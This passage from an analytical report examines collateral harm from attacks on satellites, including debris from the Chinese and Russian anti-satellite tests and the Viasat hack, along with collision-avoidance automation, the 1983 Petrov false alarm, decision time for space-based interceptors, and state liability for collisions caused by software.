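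The five headings are still a useful list for testers, who could replace some of the ratings with test results. The override rating, for example, could become the share of trials in which an operator stopped the weapon before it hit the wrong target.

### Tests with targeting systems already in use

There seems to be no published seeded-error test of operators using a targeting system in military service. The closest military evidence is the West Point experiment, in which cadets received simulated advice about pictures of aircraft. The public accuracy figures for Maven measure how well the software recognises objects, not how many of its mistakes officers catch.

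Armed forces may have run such tests and classified the results. They have reason to, because a detailed report could show an enemy which decoys fool both the software and the people who review its recommendations. But a force could publish how many errors it planted, how many the reviewers caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected, without describing the errors.

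## How attacks in space cause collateral harm

An attack on a satellite can harm civilians in two ways. Fragments of a destroyed satellite may hit other spacecraft for years afterwards. People on the ground may also lose services such as navigation or internet access, even if the attacker only jams or hacks the system.

So far, the only collateral harm from wartime attacks on space systems has been the loss of services. Ricci Bitti (2025), in *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)*, knows of no case in which a state has used an anti-satellite weapon against another state's satellite. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) finds that armed forces in current conflicts use only non-destructive counterspace weapons. Evidence about debris therefore comes from accidents and from tests by the United States, Russia, China and India.

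### The tests of 2007 and 2021

On 11 January 2007, China hit one of its own ageing weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports an impact altitude of 865 kilometres and 3,536 fragments larger than ten centimetres, roughly the smallest size that ground stations routinely track.

Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1408, with a missile on 15 November 2021. *The Dangerous Fallout of Russia’s Anti-Satellite Missile Test* (Panda, 2021) puts the strike at an altitude of about 480 kilometres. *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (U.S. Space Command, 2021) reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that day, and *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) gives more than 1,800.

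| | China, 2007 | Russia, 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altitude | 865 km | about 480 km |
| Trackable fragments | 3,536 | more than 1,800 |
| Still in orbit | at most 2,773 in early 2026 | about 300 in February 2023 |

The Secure World Foundation reports that 2,773 of the 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all four countries' tests are still in orbit. This is a combined total, so at most 2,773 Chinese pieces remain. Most of the remaining pieces are probably Chinese, because the Russian debris fell much faster. The foundation found that only about 300 Russian pieces were left after 15 months.

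Both tests soon affected other operators. According to CelesTrak's *Chinese ASAT Test*, NASA moved its Terra satellite in June 2007 to avoid a 7% chance of being hit the next day by a fragment from the Chinese test. eoPortal's *Orbital debris* reports that fragments from the Russian test passed close to working satellites in surges, with tens of thousands of close approaches in some weeks. The Russian debris also endangered the crew of the International Space Station.

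### Why altitude decides how long debris lasts

Even hundreds of kilometres up, there is a little air. It slows a fragment, which sinks into denser air and slows more, until it burns up. The deceleration from drag is:

a = ½ρv²C(A/m)

In this formula, ρ is the density of the air, v is the fragment's speed, C depends on its shape, A is the area it presents to the air and m is its mass. Density varies far more than speed between low orbits. In standard models, the air at 865 kilometres is roughly one hundredth as dense as at 480 kilometres, so the same fragment initially slows at about one hundredth the rate.

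A collision also throws fragments into new orbits. A fragment thrown upwards still returns to about the altitude of the collision on each orbit, so fragments from a low collision keep passing through denser air. Light, flat pieces fall sooner than heavy, compact ones. Solar activity also brings debris down sooner by heating the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases drag. Between 2021 and 2025, radars recorded a slight decrease in small debris at 700 to 750 kilometres, which NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) suggests may be linked to rising solar activity.

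These variables make long forecasts unreliable. In October 2007, an analysis published by CelesTrak predicted that 79% of the Chinese fragments catalogued by then would still be in orbit after a century. By early 2026, at least 763 of the 3,536 catalogued pieces (about 22%) had fallen, roughly the share the analysis expected to fall in 100 years. The comparison isn't exact, because trackers catalogued many of the pieces after the forecast, and those may be lighter. The Secure World Foundation still expects the trackable debris to last for decades.

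### Collision cascades

If a fragment breaks up another satellite, the new fragments can hit more satellites. A collision cascade occurs when each break-up causes, on average, more than one further break-up before its fragments leave orbit. The NASA scientist Donald Kessler described the process in 1978, and people now call it Kessler syndrome. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, treat it as a worst case that could make entire orbits unsafe for decades or centuries. A cascade would probably take years to develop, so it might not be obvious when one had begun.

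Collisions increase faster than the number of objects, because doubling the number of objects that can't steer roughly quadruples the pairs that could collide.

An accident can also produce as much debris as a weapon. In February 2009, a dead Russian satellite hit a working satellite owned by the US company Iridium. Liou reports in *An Analysis of the FY-1C, Iridium 33, and Cosmos 2251 Fragments* that this collision and the Chinese test together produced 5,579 catalogued fragments, of which almost 5,000 were still in orbit in January 2013. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces 73% of tracked debris to just 20 sources, so preventing a few large break-ups would help a great deal.

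### Estimating the chance of a collision

A first estimate treats the satellite as sweeping out a tube of space as it moves relative to the debris:

Expected collisions = objects per unit volume × cross-section × relative speed × time

A satellite with a cross-section of ten square metres, moving at ten kilometres a second relative to other objects, sweeps out about 3,200 cubic kilometres a year. If there is one object per 100 million cubic kilometres, the satellite would have about 0.00003 collisions a year on average, and a fleet of 10,000 would have about 0.3. That is roughly one collision every three years across the fleet, if none of the satellites steer to avoid collisions.

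These inputs are rather optimistic. D'Amico and colleagues report more than 42,000 tracked objects in June 2025, of which about 12,000 were working satellites. If the other 30,000 were spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 kilometres up, their density would be 2.4 per 100 million cubic kilometres. They also give 14 kilometres a second as a typical impact speed for debris. With those figures, the estimate rises to about 0.0001 collisions a year per satellite, or one a year across 10,000 satellites. This is somewhat too high, because some of the 30,000 objects orbit farther out and working satellites can avoid tracked debris.

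Most dangerous fragments are too small to track. There are more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than one centimetre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. At 14 kilometres a second, a one-centimetre piece of aluminium carries about as much energy as 30 grams of TNT. If all 1.2 million pieces were spread evenly through the same region, they would hit 10,000 satellites about 40 times a year in total.

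That result is almost certainly far too high for today's satellites. Many of them fly at around 500 kilometres, where drag removes fragments fairly quickly, while much of the debris is higher. Models such as NASA's ORDEM therefore estimate the flow of debris separately for different altitudes and sizes. The simple formula shows which inputs matter, but it can't be used to estimate the danger to a particular satellite.

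Even detailed models lack good data for the altitudes where debris lasts longest. NASA considers millimetre-sized debris the greatest penetration risk to missions in low orbit. There are around 100 million pieces of this size, compared with about 50,000 trackable objects. Few direct measurements of them exist between 600 and 1,000 kilometres, where Fengyun-1C broke up. NASA and Japan's space agency plan to test a new sensor from September 2027, but it will fly no higher than 450 kilometres.

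Debris can also endanger people in orbit. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that debris damaged the window of a Chinese Shenzhou spacecraft and led to an emergency launch.

### The attack on Viasat's network

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked the network of KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the US company Viasat. By Viasat's account, they got into the ground network through a badly configured remote-access device. They then sent commands that overwrote data in customers' modems, leaving the modems unable to connect. The satellite was unharmed. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia, and the British government said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military.

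Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating electricity automatically. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

The attack harmed anyone whose modem accepted the attacker's commands, wherever they were. This included a wind farm in Germany, far outside a danger circle drawn around a military headquarters in Kyiv. An attacker who knew the network well could perhaps have sent the commands only to modems in military use, but would have needed to know which ones those were.

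Jamming drowns out a signal with radio noise and usually stops causing harm when the transmitter is switched off. It can still be serious because aircraft and ships rely on satellite navigation. Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) describes how Russian jamming of GPS, the US navigation system, affects civil aviation. Spoofing, which broadcasts false signals, can be worse because a pilot may not realise that the displayed position is wrong.

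### Satellites with military and civilian users

The US Space Force runs GPS, which guides bombs and helps ambulances find addresses. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* notes that the growing role of commercial satellites in wars has raised the question of whether they are legitimate targets.

A commercial satellite can become a military objective when an army uses it, just as a school can when troops are in it. But if the army can switch its traffic to another satellite within seconds, destroying the first one may bring no definite military advantage. A ground station or the army's own terminals might then be a better target.

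States disagree about whether a satellite can be targeted because an enemy might use it later. The Pentagon's law of war manual refers to an object's "intended or possible use", while the British and Australian manuals mention only intended use. Almost any communications satellite could carry military messages, so the US wording could expose many more of them to attack. Evidence of a military contract would be a much better reason to treat a satellite as a target than its ability to carry military messages.

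Ownership can be just as complicated. The European company Airbus built the Express AM7 satellite for a Russian state company, and a German firm sells some of the satellite's capacity to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. An attack on it could cut off service to people in countries not involved in the war.

Some commercial satellites carry a separate military device that shares their power and steering. If the device alone is a military objective, an attacker has to count damage to the rest of the satellite as collateral damage. If the whole satellite is a military objective, many states would not count damage to its civilian parts.

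### Why there is no standard estimate for orbit

The US method for estimating collateral damage on the ground doesn't cover satellites. A planner who aims a 450-kilogram bomb at a barracks can be practically certain that its fragments won't reach a hospital three kilometres away. In orbit there is no safe distance, because a fragment keeps moving at more than seven kilometres a second and may cross the paths of satellites on the other side of the Earth.

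The planner also doesn't know enough about the target. The number of fragments depends on the target's mass, structure and materials, which the enemy probably keeps secret. NASA has software that makes a first estimate of the risk to astronauts after a break-up, but its data come from laboratory tests and a handful of past collisions, which may not resemble the planned attack.

Suppose an attack leaves 3,000 trackable fragments spread evenly between 750 and 950 kilometres, where 500 working satellites fly. With the original cross-section and speed, the formula gives about 0.036 collisions a year, or roughly one over 30 years if no fragments fall and no satellites manoeuvre to avoid them. Drag and avoidance would reduce the total, while smaller fragments and newly launched satellites would increase it, perhaps by much more. The number of future satellites is unknown because companies haven't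 yet decided how many to build.

Loss of service is just as difficult to estimate. Suppose an enemy air force controls armed drones through a commercial satellite, and planners want to jam all the frequencies on the satellite equipment it uses. The satellite operator leases some of those frequencies to a company that subleases them to another, which sells connections to government agencies, charities and oil firms. The signals are encrypted, the last company won't name its customers, and more than half of the area that would lose service is at sea or in neutral countries. Planners could map the affected area accurately and still not know whether a hospital there had another connection.

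US forces have no shared method for estimating the effects of jamming and hacking, although commanders are supposed to consider developing one. A useful first step would be to ask service providers in peacetime which of their customers run essential services and what backup those customers have. The providers might refuse, since an enemy could use the same list to choose targets.

### Which harms count towards proportionality

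The proportionality rule applies only to "attacks", and lawyers disagree about what counts as one in space. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert statement of the law on cyber operations, excludes operations that cause only temporary, reversible effects, and the United States takes the same view. The ICRC holds that an operation expected to disable an object is an attack even if it causes no physical damage.

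The difference matters in the Viasat case. Viasat said the commands didn't leave the modems permanently unusable, so on a narrow reading the hackers may not have carried out an attack, in which case the proportionality rule wouldn't apply. On the ICRC's reading, disabling tens of thousands of civilian modems was an attack, and the planners had to weigh that harm beforehand.

If an operation is an attack, the next dispute is over which of its consequences planners must count. The Pentagon's manual includes "immediate or direct harms foreseeably resulting from the attack", but not remote harms, inconvenience or temporary disruption. Two US military lawyers who advise on space operations apply this to the jamming example and conclude that planners could ignore speculative damage to oil equipment, the companies' lost business, and a possible shortage of diesel for lorries that deliver food. US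 policy calls for commanders to consider some wider effects on civilians, but as a supplement to the law.

This kind of limit on which consequences count is necessary because no commander can trace every effect of a lost signal through the world economy, but it may exclude the effects that matter most to civilians. Some legal commentators would count the consequences of losing civilian use of a shared satellite. In 2023, the ICRC recommended that states avoid military operations that disrupt space systems needed for essential civilian services, whether or not those operations count as attacks.

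Part of the disagreement comes from treating delayed harm and indirect harm as the same thing. A fragment that smashes a weather satellite after 20 years causes delayed but direct damage. Jamming that stops a fuel plant, and therefore food deliveries, causes indirect harm within days. The US phrase "immediate or direct" seems to allow the fragment's damage to be counted, provided the collision was foreseeable.

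Planners can foresee that thousands of long-lived fragments in a busy orbit will probably hit something, even if they can't foresee which satellite, just as someone who scatters mines on a road can expect a vehicle to hit one without knowing whose. The delay before a collision is therefore a poor reason to leave debris out of the assessment. Uncertainty is a better reason to give a single predicted collision less weight, but it also includes the small chance that an attack helps start a cascade of collisions, which could harm people for generations.

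A state that builds anti-satellite missiles can't excuse itself by never studying where their debris would go, because attackers are also responsible for harm they should have foreseen. The Woomera Manual, a treatise on the law of military space activities, gives legal advisers a common reference. Its academic drafters consulted 24 states and the ICRC, but it isn't binding, so governments can still disagree about remote harm.

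### Pledges against destructive tests

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it doesn't ban missiles that destroy satellites. It requires states to consult others before an activity that could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful use of space. No state had formally held such consultations in the treaty's first 56 years, a period that includes both the Chinese and Russian tests.

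In April 2022, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched directly at satellites. More than 30 other countries have since made the same pledge. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on all states to make it. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. None of the three had made the pledge as of September 2025, according to D'Amico and colleagues. The United States was therefore the only country to have made it among those known to have destroyed a satellite with such a missile.

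A state gives up fairly little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, because it can still test a missile without hitting a satellite. *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) describes several non-destructive tests that China has carried out since 2007, and the U.S. Space Force says the weapon China used in 2007 developed into an operational system. Ending destructive tests would keep a lot of debris out of orbit in peacetime. But the pledge doesn't ban the missiles or their use in war, and it would not have covered the hacking of Viasat's network.

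## Human oversight of automated satellites and space-based weapons

A satellite operator often has days to decide whether to dodge a piece of debris. Officers watching for nuclear missiles have minutes, and an orbital weapon meant to hit a missile as it climbs may have to fire about 20 seconds after sensors detect the launch. The less time there is, the more of the decision people have to make in advance.

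### Dodging a collision

Radars and telescopes measure where an object is, and software calculates its orbit and projects it forwards. When two projected paths come close, operators receive a warning, and D'Amico and colleagues report that they often arrange by email who will move. The usual guide is the probability of a collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, a standard approximation is:

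P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the predicted distance between the objects as they pass, R is their combined radius and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position. The table uses d = 200 metres and R = 5 metres.

| Uncertainty | Chance of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1.2 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| 100 m | 1.7 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
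| 50 m | 1.7 in a million | No | Yes |
| 30 m | practically zero | No | No |

If two objects will pass 200 metres apart, better tracking first raises the estimated probability of a collision, because it rules out a gap of kilometres, and then lowers it as the 200-metre gap becomes certain. An operator who waits may therefore learn that no manoeuvre is necessary, but a late manoeuvre needs more fuel to move the satellite the same distance.

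The table's two thresholds come from a filing to the US communications regulator by SpaceX (2026), which runs the Starlink internet satellites. The company gives 1 in 10,000 as the industry standard and 3 in 10 million as its own threshold. A large fleet needs a strict threshold because small risks add up over many close approaches. If its operator ignored a million close approaches, each with a risk just under 1 in 10,000, it could expect about 100 collisions, compared with about 0.3 if each risk were just under SpaceX's threshold.

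Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. They made 50,666 in the six months to November 2024, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). The fleet grew and SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, so the increase doesn't show that orbits became four times as dangerous.

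A person who spent one minute approving each manoeuvre would need 19 hours a day. At half an hour each, the work would occupy 71 analysts on eight-hour shifts. It might not prevent many failures, either. SpaceX lists 22 events in which its satellites did not reduce the risk as intended, and attributes all of them to poor, late or missing data:

- In 12 cases, radar tracking of the other object was inconsistent.
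- In five, the other satellite had just launched and nobody had shared or checked its path properly.
- In three, a website outage delayed the warning.
- In two, the other satellite could manoeuvre, but its operator supplied inaccurate data or none.

An analyst approving manoeuvres would have had the same bad data. These are the company's own figures, and few other operators publish anything comparable. Based on these figures, people seem more useful for setting the threshold, getting better data from other operators and suspending malfunctioning software than for approving manoeuvres.

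### When nobody moves, or both do

Having days to decide doesn't help if an operator misses a message. In late August 2019, the US military warned of a close approach between the European Space Agency's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and SpaceX's Starlink 44. When the two operators exchanged emails on 28 August, the estimated risk of collision was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX saw no need to move its satellite. The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said afterwards that a bug in its on-call paging system had stopped its operator from seeing the later messages.

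The agency moved Aeolus on 2 September, roughly half an orbit before the closest approach, raising its path by about 350 metres. SpaceX's original decision was reasonable for a risk of 1 in 50,000, but its staff failed to reconsider it when the estimated risk changed. Software can do this kind of rechecking well.

Two automated satellites can cancel out each other's attempts to avoid a collision. If the software on both responds by climbing 300 metres, they will still be on course to collide, 300 metres higher up. If each chose at random between climbing and descending, both would move in the same direction half the time. Operators can catch this by publishing planned manoeuvres and checking the new paths against each other, but there may be no time to check if both satellites move at the last minute.

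The remedy is for operators to agree beforehand which satellite moves. SpaceX says it usually moves its own. If another satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, its operator is typically responsible at first, and SpaceX takes over closer to the approach, so it can still move if the other operator's manoeuvre fails. After people negotiate the rule once, the software can apply it thousands of times.

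Coordination to avoid satellite collisions works only with operators who cooperate. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often do not share their satellites' predicted paths or contact details. One Chinese satellite prompted 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres in six months.

Operators can disagree about what happened even when they talk to each other. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, writes that a Starlink satellite and one owned by rival OneWeb came dangerously close to colliding in 2021. OneWeb said at the time that SpaceX had switched off its automated avoidance system so that OneWeb could steer clear. If OneWeb's account is right, people intervened to make sure that only one satellite moved. SpaceX told the regulator that the two would not have collided anyway.

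### The false alarm of 1983

Early-warning satellites look for the heat of a rocket engine. During the Cold War, a missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, so Soviet officers had to judge a warning within minutes to leave their leaders time to respond.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket engines.

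Petrov explained his reasoning to the journalist David Hoffman, who published the interview in the Washington Post in 1999. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, since a smaller attack would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed nothing, although missiles would not yet have risen above their horizon. Petrov spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut and later called the decision a 50-50 guess.

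The case is good evidence that a person can notice when a result makes no sense, even if a machine reports it with high confidence. The software could recognise something that looked like a rocket engine, but it could not judge whether anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

The Petrov case is much weaker evidence of how reliable human judgement is. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night, but wrong in a real attack. It is also a single case, which people remember because it ended well. The outcome may have depended partly on who was on shift, since Petrov thought that his civilian education had made a difference and that the career soldiers he worked with might have passed the warning on as genuine.

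The case also does not prove that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have waited for radar data. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim. Petrov did at least spare nervous leaders a false warning that they would have had only minutes to assess.

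### A time budget for interceptors in orbit

An intercontinental missile is easiest to see while its engines are burning, and destroying it then stops all its warheads. Ships and aircraft are often too far away to reach it in time, so one proposal is to keep interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates how quickly such a system would have to fire at two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the faster-burning, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18.

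The time left for a decision is:

Decision time = latest useful interception − detection − tracking − interceptor flight

Satellites could detect a Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch and would need another 20 seconds of tracking to aim the interceptor. The interceptor must hit the missile no later than 285 seconds after launch, just before the missile's engines finish burning. If the interceptor needs 220 seconds to get there, people have no time to decide whether to fire it (285 − 45 − 20 − 220 = 0).

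| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engines burn for | 289 s | about 170 s |
| Sensors detect the launch at | 45 s | 30 s |
| Interceptors can fire from | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
| Flight time if they fire at once | 220 s | 120 s |
| Flight time after a 30-second decision | 190 s | 90 s |
| Interceptors in orbit per missile, firing at once | at least 400 | at least 1,600 |
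| Interceptors in orbit per missile, with 30 seconds to decide | at least 500 | at least 3,600 |

A commander can have time to decide, but only with more interceptors. At four kilometres a second, an interceptor that waits 30 seconds loses about 120 kilometres of reach. The area it can protect shrinks with the square of its reach, so interceptors have to be closer together. The effect is worse for the Hwasong-18, because 30 seconds is a quarter of the available flight time. Defending against ten of them launched together would take about 36,000 interceptors with the 30-second wait, compared with about 16,000 without it.

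These figures are optimistic because they assume that the interceptors work perfectly and because they exclude Alaska and the northern cities. Protecting Alaska as well would mean hitting the Hwasong-15 by 260 seconds and the Hwasong-18 by 145 seconds. However, an interceptor is sometimes closer than in the worst case, which would leave a few spare seconds. The American Physical Society also notes that better sensors and machine learning might shorten the tracking time, though nobody has measured by how much.

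Thirty seconds would give an officer time to ask whether the launch is real, what kind of missile it is and whether the defences are working. But this officer would be worse off than Petrov, who could expect radar evidence before Soviet leaders had to act. For most launches, the engines would burn out before a distant radar could provide much more information.

### What officials have said about Golden Dome

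President Trump ordered a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, on 27 January 2025. The order asked for a plan that included large numbers of interceptors in orbit (Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). By spring 2026, the programme's estimated cost had risen to $185 billion and the interceptors were no longer essential to it. Their inclusion now depends on whether industry can supply them affordably, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*.

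Officials have been less definite about what people will decide. In April 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a shield that would be "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Defense Daily reports that he has also said the people fighting should be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to move towards full automation as a battle speeds up.

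Another Golden Dome official, Holmes, said AI would help present options quickly to decision-makers, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). On a panel with Guetlein, recorded in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland*, one speaker said the president needs more time and more options.

Those aims are realistic for some parts of the shield. A North Korean warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes after the missile's engines stop, so a commander could choose among options. Against a Hwasong-18 missile that is still climbing, the "none" setting would probably make the interceptors arrive too late. An officer with 30 seconds to decide would be in much the same position as the officer who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target.

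No official seems to have said publicly whether a person would have to approve each launch of an orbital interceptor. Under Directive 3000.09, a fully automatic interceptor would probably need senior review, because the exemption for weapons that defend ships and bases doesn't cover those that defend a whole country.

### Giving permission in advance

If there is no time to decide during the launch, people can decide beforehand what the system may do. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* argues that the US Space Force should write these limits into its doctrine and build them into its satellites. The satellites would also record every automatic decision so that commanders could review it later.

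For interceptors, this could mean that the president allows automatic firing for 24 hours during a crisis. The software could fire only at a rocket that rises from a specified part of North Korea and appears on two different kinds of sensor. It could use no more than a set number of interceptors, and a person could switch the software off at any time.

There is a strong case for letting space-based missile interceptors fire automatically. A single warhead could kill a million people in a large city, and few other things look like a long-range missile's exhaust. The interceptor is also aimed at a machine, which makes it closer to a ship's guns than to software that picks out individuals.

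A false alarm is still possible and could do harm even if the error rate is low. Suppose sensors detect 50 harmless rocket launches a year from the permitted area, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. It would fire wrongly about once in 20 years. If automatic firing were on for only ten days a year, and the launches were spread evenly, the rate would fall to about once in 730 years. But those ten days would be during a crisis, when the other side is most likely to test missiles and to see an American launch as the start of a war.

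A mistaken interception is less terrible than a mistaken nuclear strike, which a false warning could have caused in 1983, but it could still be very dangerous. The American Physical Society notes that many North Korean missiles would be over China when the interceptors reached them, and that any interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia. A successful hit can also leave the warhead intact, which then falls short and explodes in another country.

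Other states would have to worry about the interceptors even if nobody fired them. An interceptor that can hit a missile can also hit a satellite, and a constellation that covers North Korea would threaten China's missiles too. Stein and colleagues argue that the system would be expensive and easy to get around, and would encourage destabilising responses. Software limits would do little to reassure a state that can't inspect them.

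Automatic defence of satellites raises a similar problem, because it is often unclear why another satellite is approaching. It may be inspecting, carrying out a repair, drifting after a fault or preparing an attack. In 2021 China's space station moved twice to avoid Starlink satellites, and Ormsbee cites a Chinese source who wondered whether SpaceX was testing China's reactions. D'Amico and colleagues also warn that one side could mistake a debris strike for an attack, and suggest that the United States, Russia and China develop ways to tell the two apart.

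A radio signal takes about 0.12 seconds to travel from the ground to a satellite in geostationary orbit. The Space Review overstates this delay when it describes an early-warning satellite with seconds to react to an approaching craft and attributes the impossibility of human control to a massive signal delay. Analysing the threat and getting approval take far longer than sending the signal, and jamming can cut the link altogether. In low orbit, a weapon may leave only minutes to respond, according to *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025).

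A sensible rule would let a satellite move out of the way automatically but require a person's approval before it fires or jams anything. A needless manoeuvre wastes fuel and may disrupt service, but a needless shot could start a war. The rule would leave some satellites undefended when communications fail, which seems acceptable if other satellites can take over their work.

### Who answers for a collision caused by software

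Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. Companies' activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the state, but the treaty doesn't specify how closely the state must supervise them. SpaceX's half-yearly filings to the US regulator are one form of supervision. They let officials examine the system's record without approving each manoeuvre.

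The 1972 Liability Convention sets out when a launching state must pay for damage caused by its space objects. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. It is liable for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault. For damage to another state's satellite in space, it is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible, and the convention does not define fault.

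Suppose a US company launches a satellite from Florida and later updates the satellite's collision-avoidance software. An error in the update causes the satellite to steer into a Japanese weather satellite, without any person having approved the manoeuvre.

Under Article VI, the United States can't avoid responsibility by saying that a private company, or its software, made the decision. Japan would still have to show that the United States broke an obligation, for example by licensing the company and then ignoring repeated reports of faults. Under the Liability Convention, Japan's claim would depend on how the error got there:

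- If engineers knew about the error or skipped a normal test, fault would be fairly easy to show.
- If they tested the update thoroughly and could not have foreseen the error, the United States could argue that nobody was at fault, and Japan might have to bear the loss.
- If the Japanese satellite had moved without warning, its own operator could be partly or wholly to blame.

Japan would also need the company's logs to find out which of these had happened. If the same software error instead caused a fragment of the satellite to fall on a house in Japan, the United States would have to pay for the house regardless of fault, so Japan would not need to find out.

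There are few precedents. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canadian territory in 1978, but that damage was on the ground. No state seems to have won compensation under the convention for a collision in orbit.

Ormsbee proposes a "reasonable person" standard for automated systems and would make states liable for later damage from the debris as well. Common practice could help define what is reasonable. An operator whose software ignored a 1 in 1,000 collision risk would look careless by the industry's threshold, but a 1 in 100,000 risk exceeds only SpaceX's stricter one.

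He also argues that automation has made the treaty's duty to consult other states obsolete, because software decides in a split second. This describes weapons better than collision avoidance, where it seems exaggerated because operators usually have hours or days and can agree on rules long before that.

The law is least clear when the software hits a military satellite. Massingham and Stephens, in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, worry that Article VI, read literally, could make a state responsible for a use of force it neither intended nor knew about. International law normally holds a state responsible for a private group's actions only if the state had "effective control" over them, which is much harder to prove. They see a good argument that a genuine mistake should not count as starting an armed conflict, but it isn't clear what counts as a mistake if the state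 never required a fail-safe. They find no state practice that settles the point.

Their suggestions include stricter national laws and talks between armed forces to agree on safe zones for autonomous systems. Such talks could also cover how to share evidence after an accident. If a software fault causes one country's satellite to destroy another's, the government responsible may have only hours to convince the other country that it was an accident. A log that foreign engineers can examine would be more persuasive than a denial.
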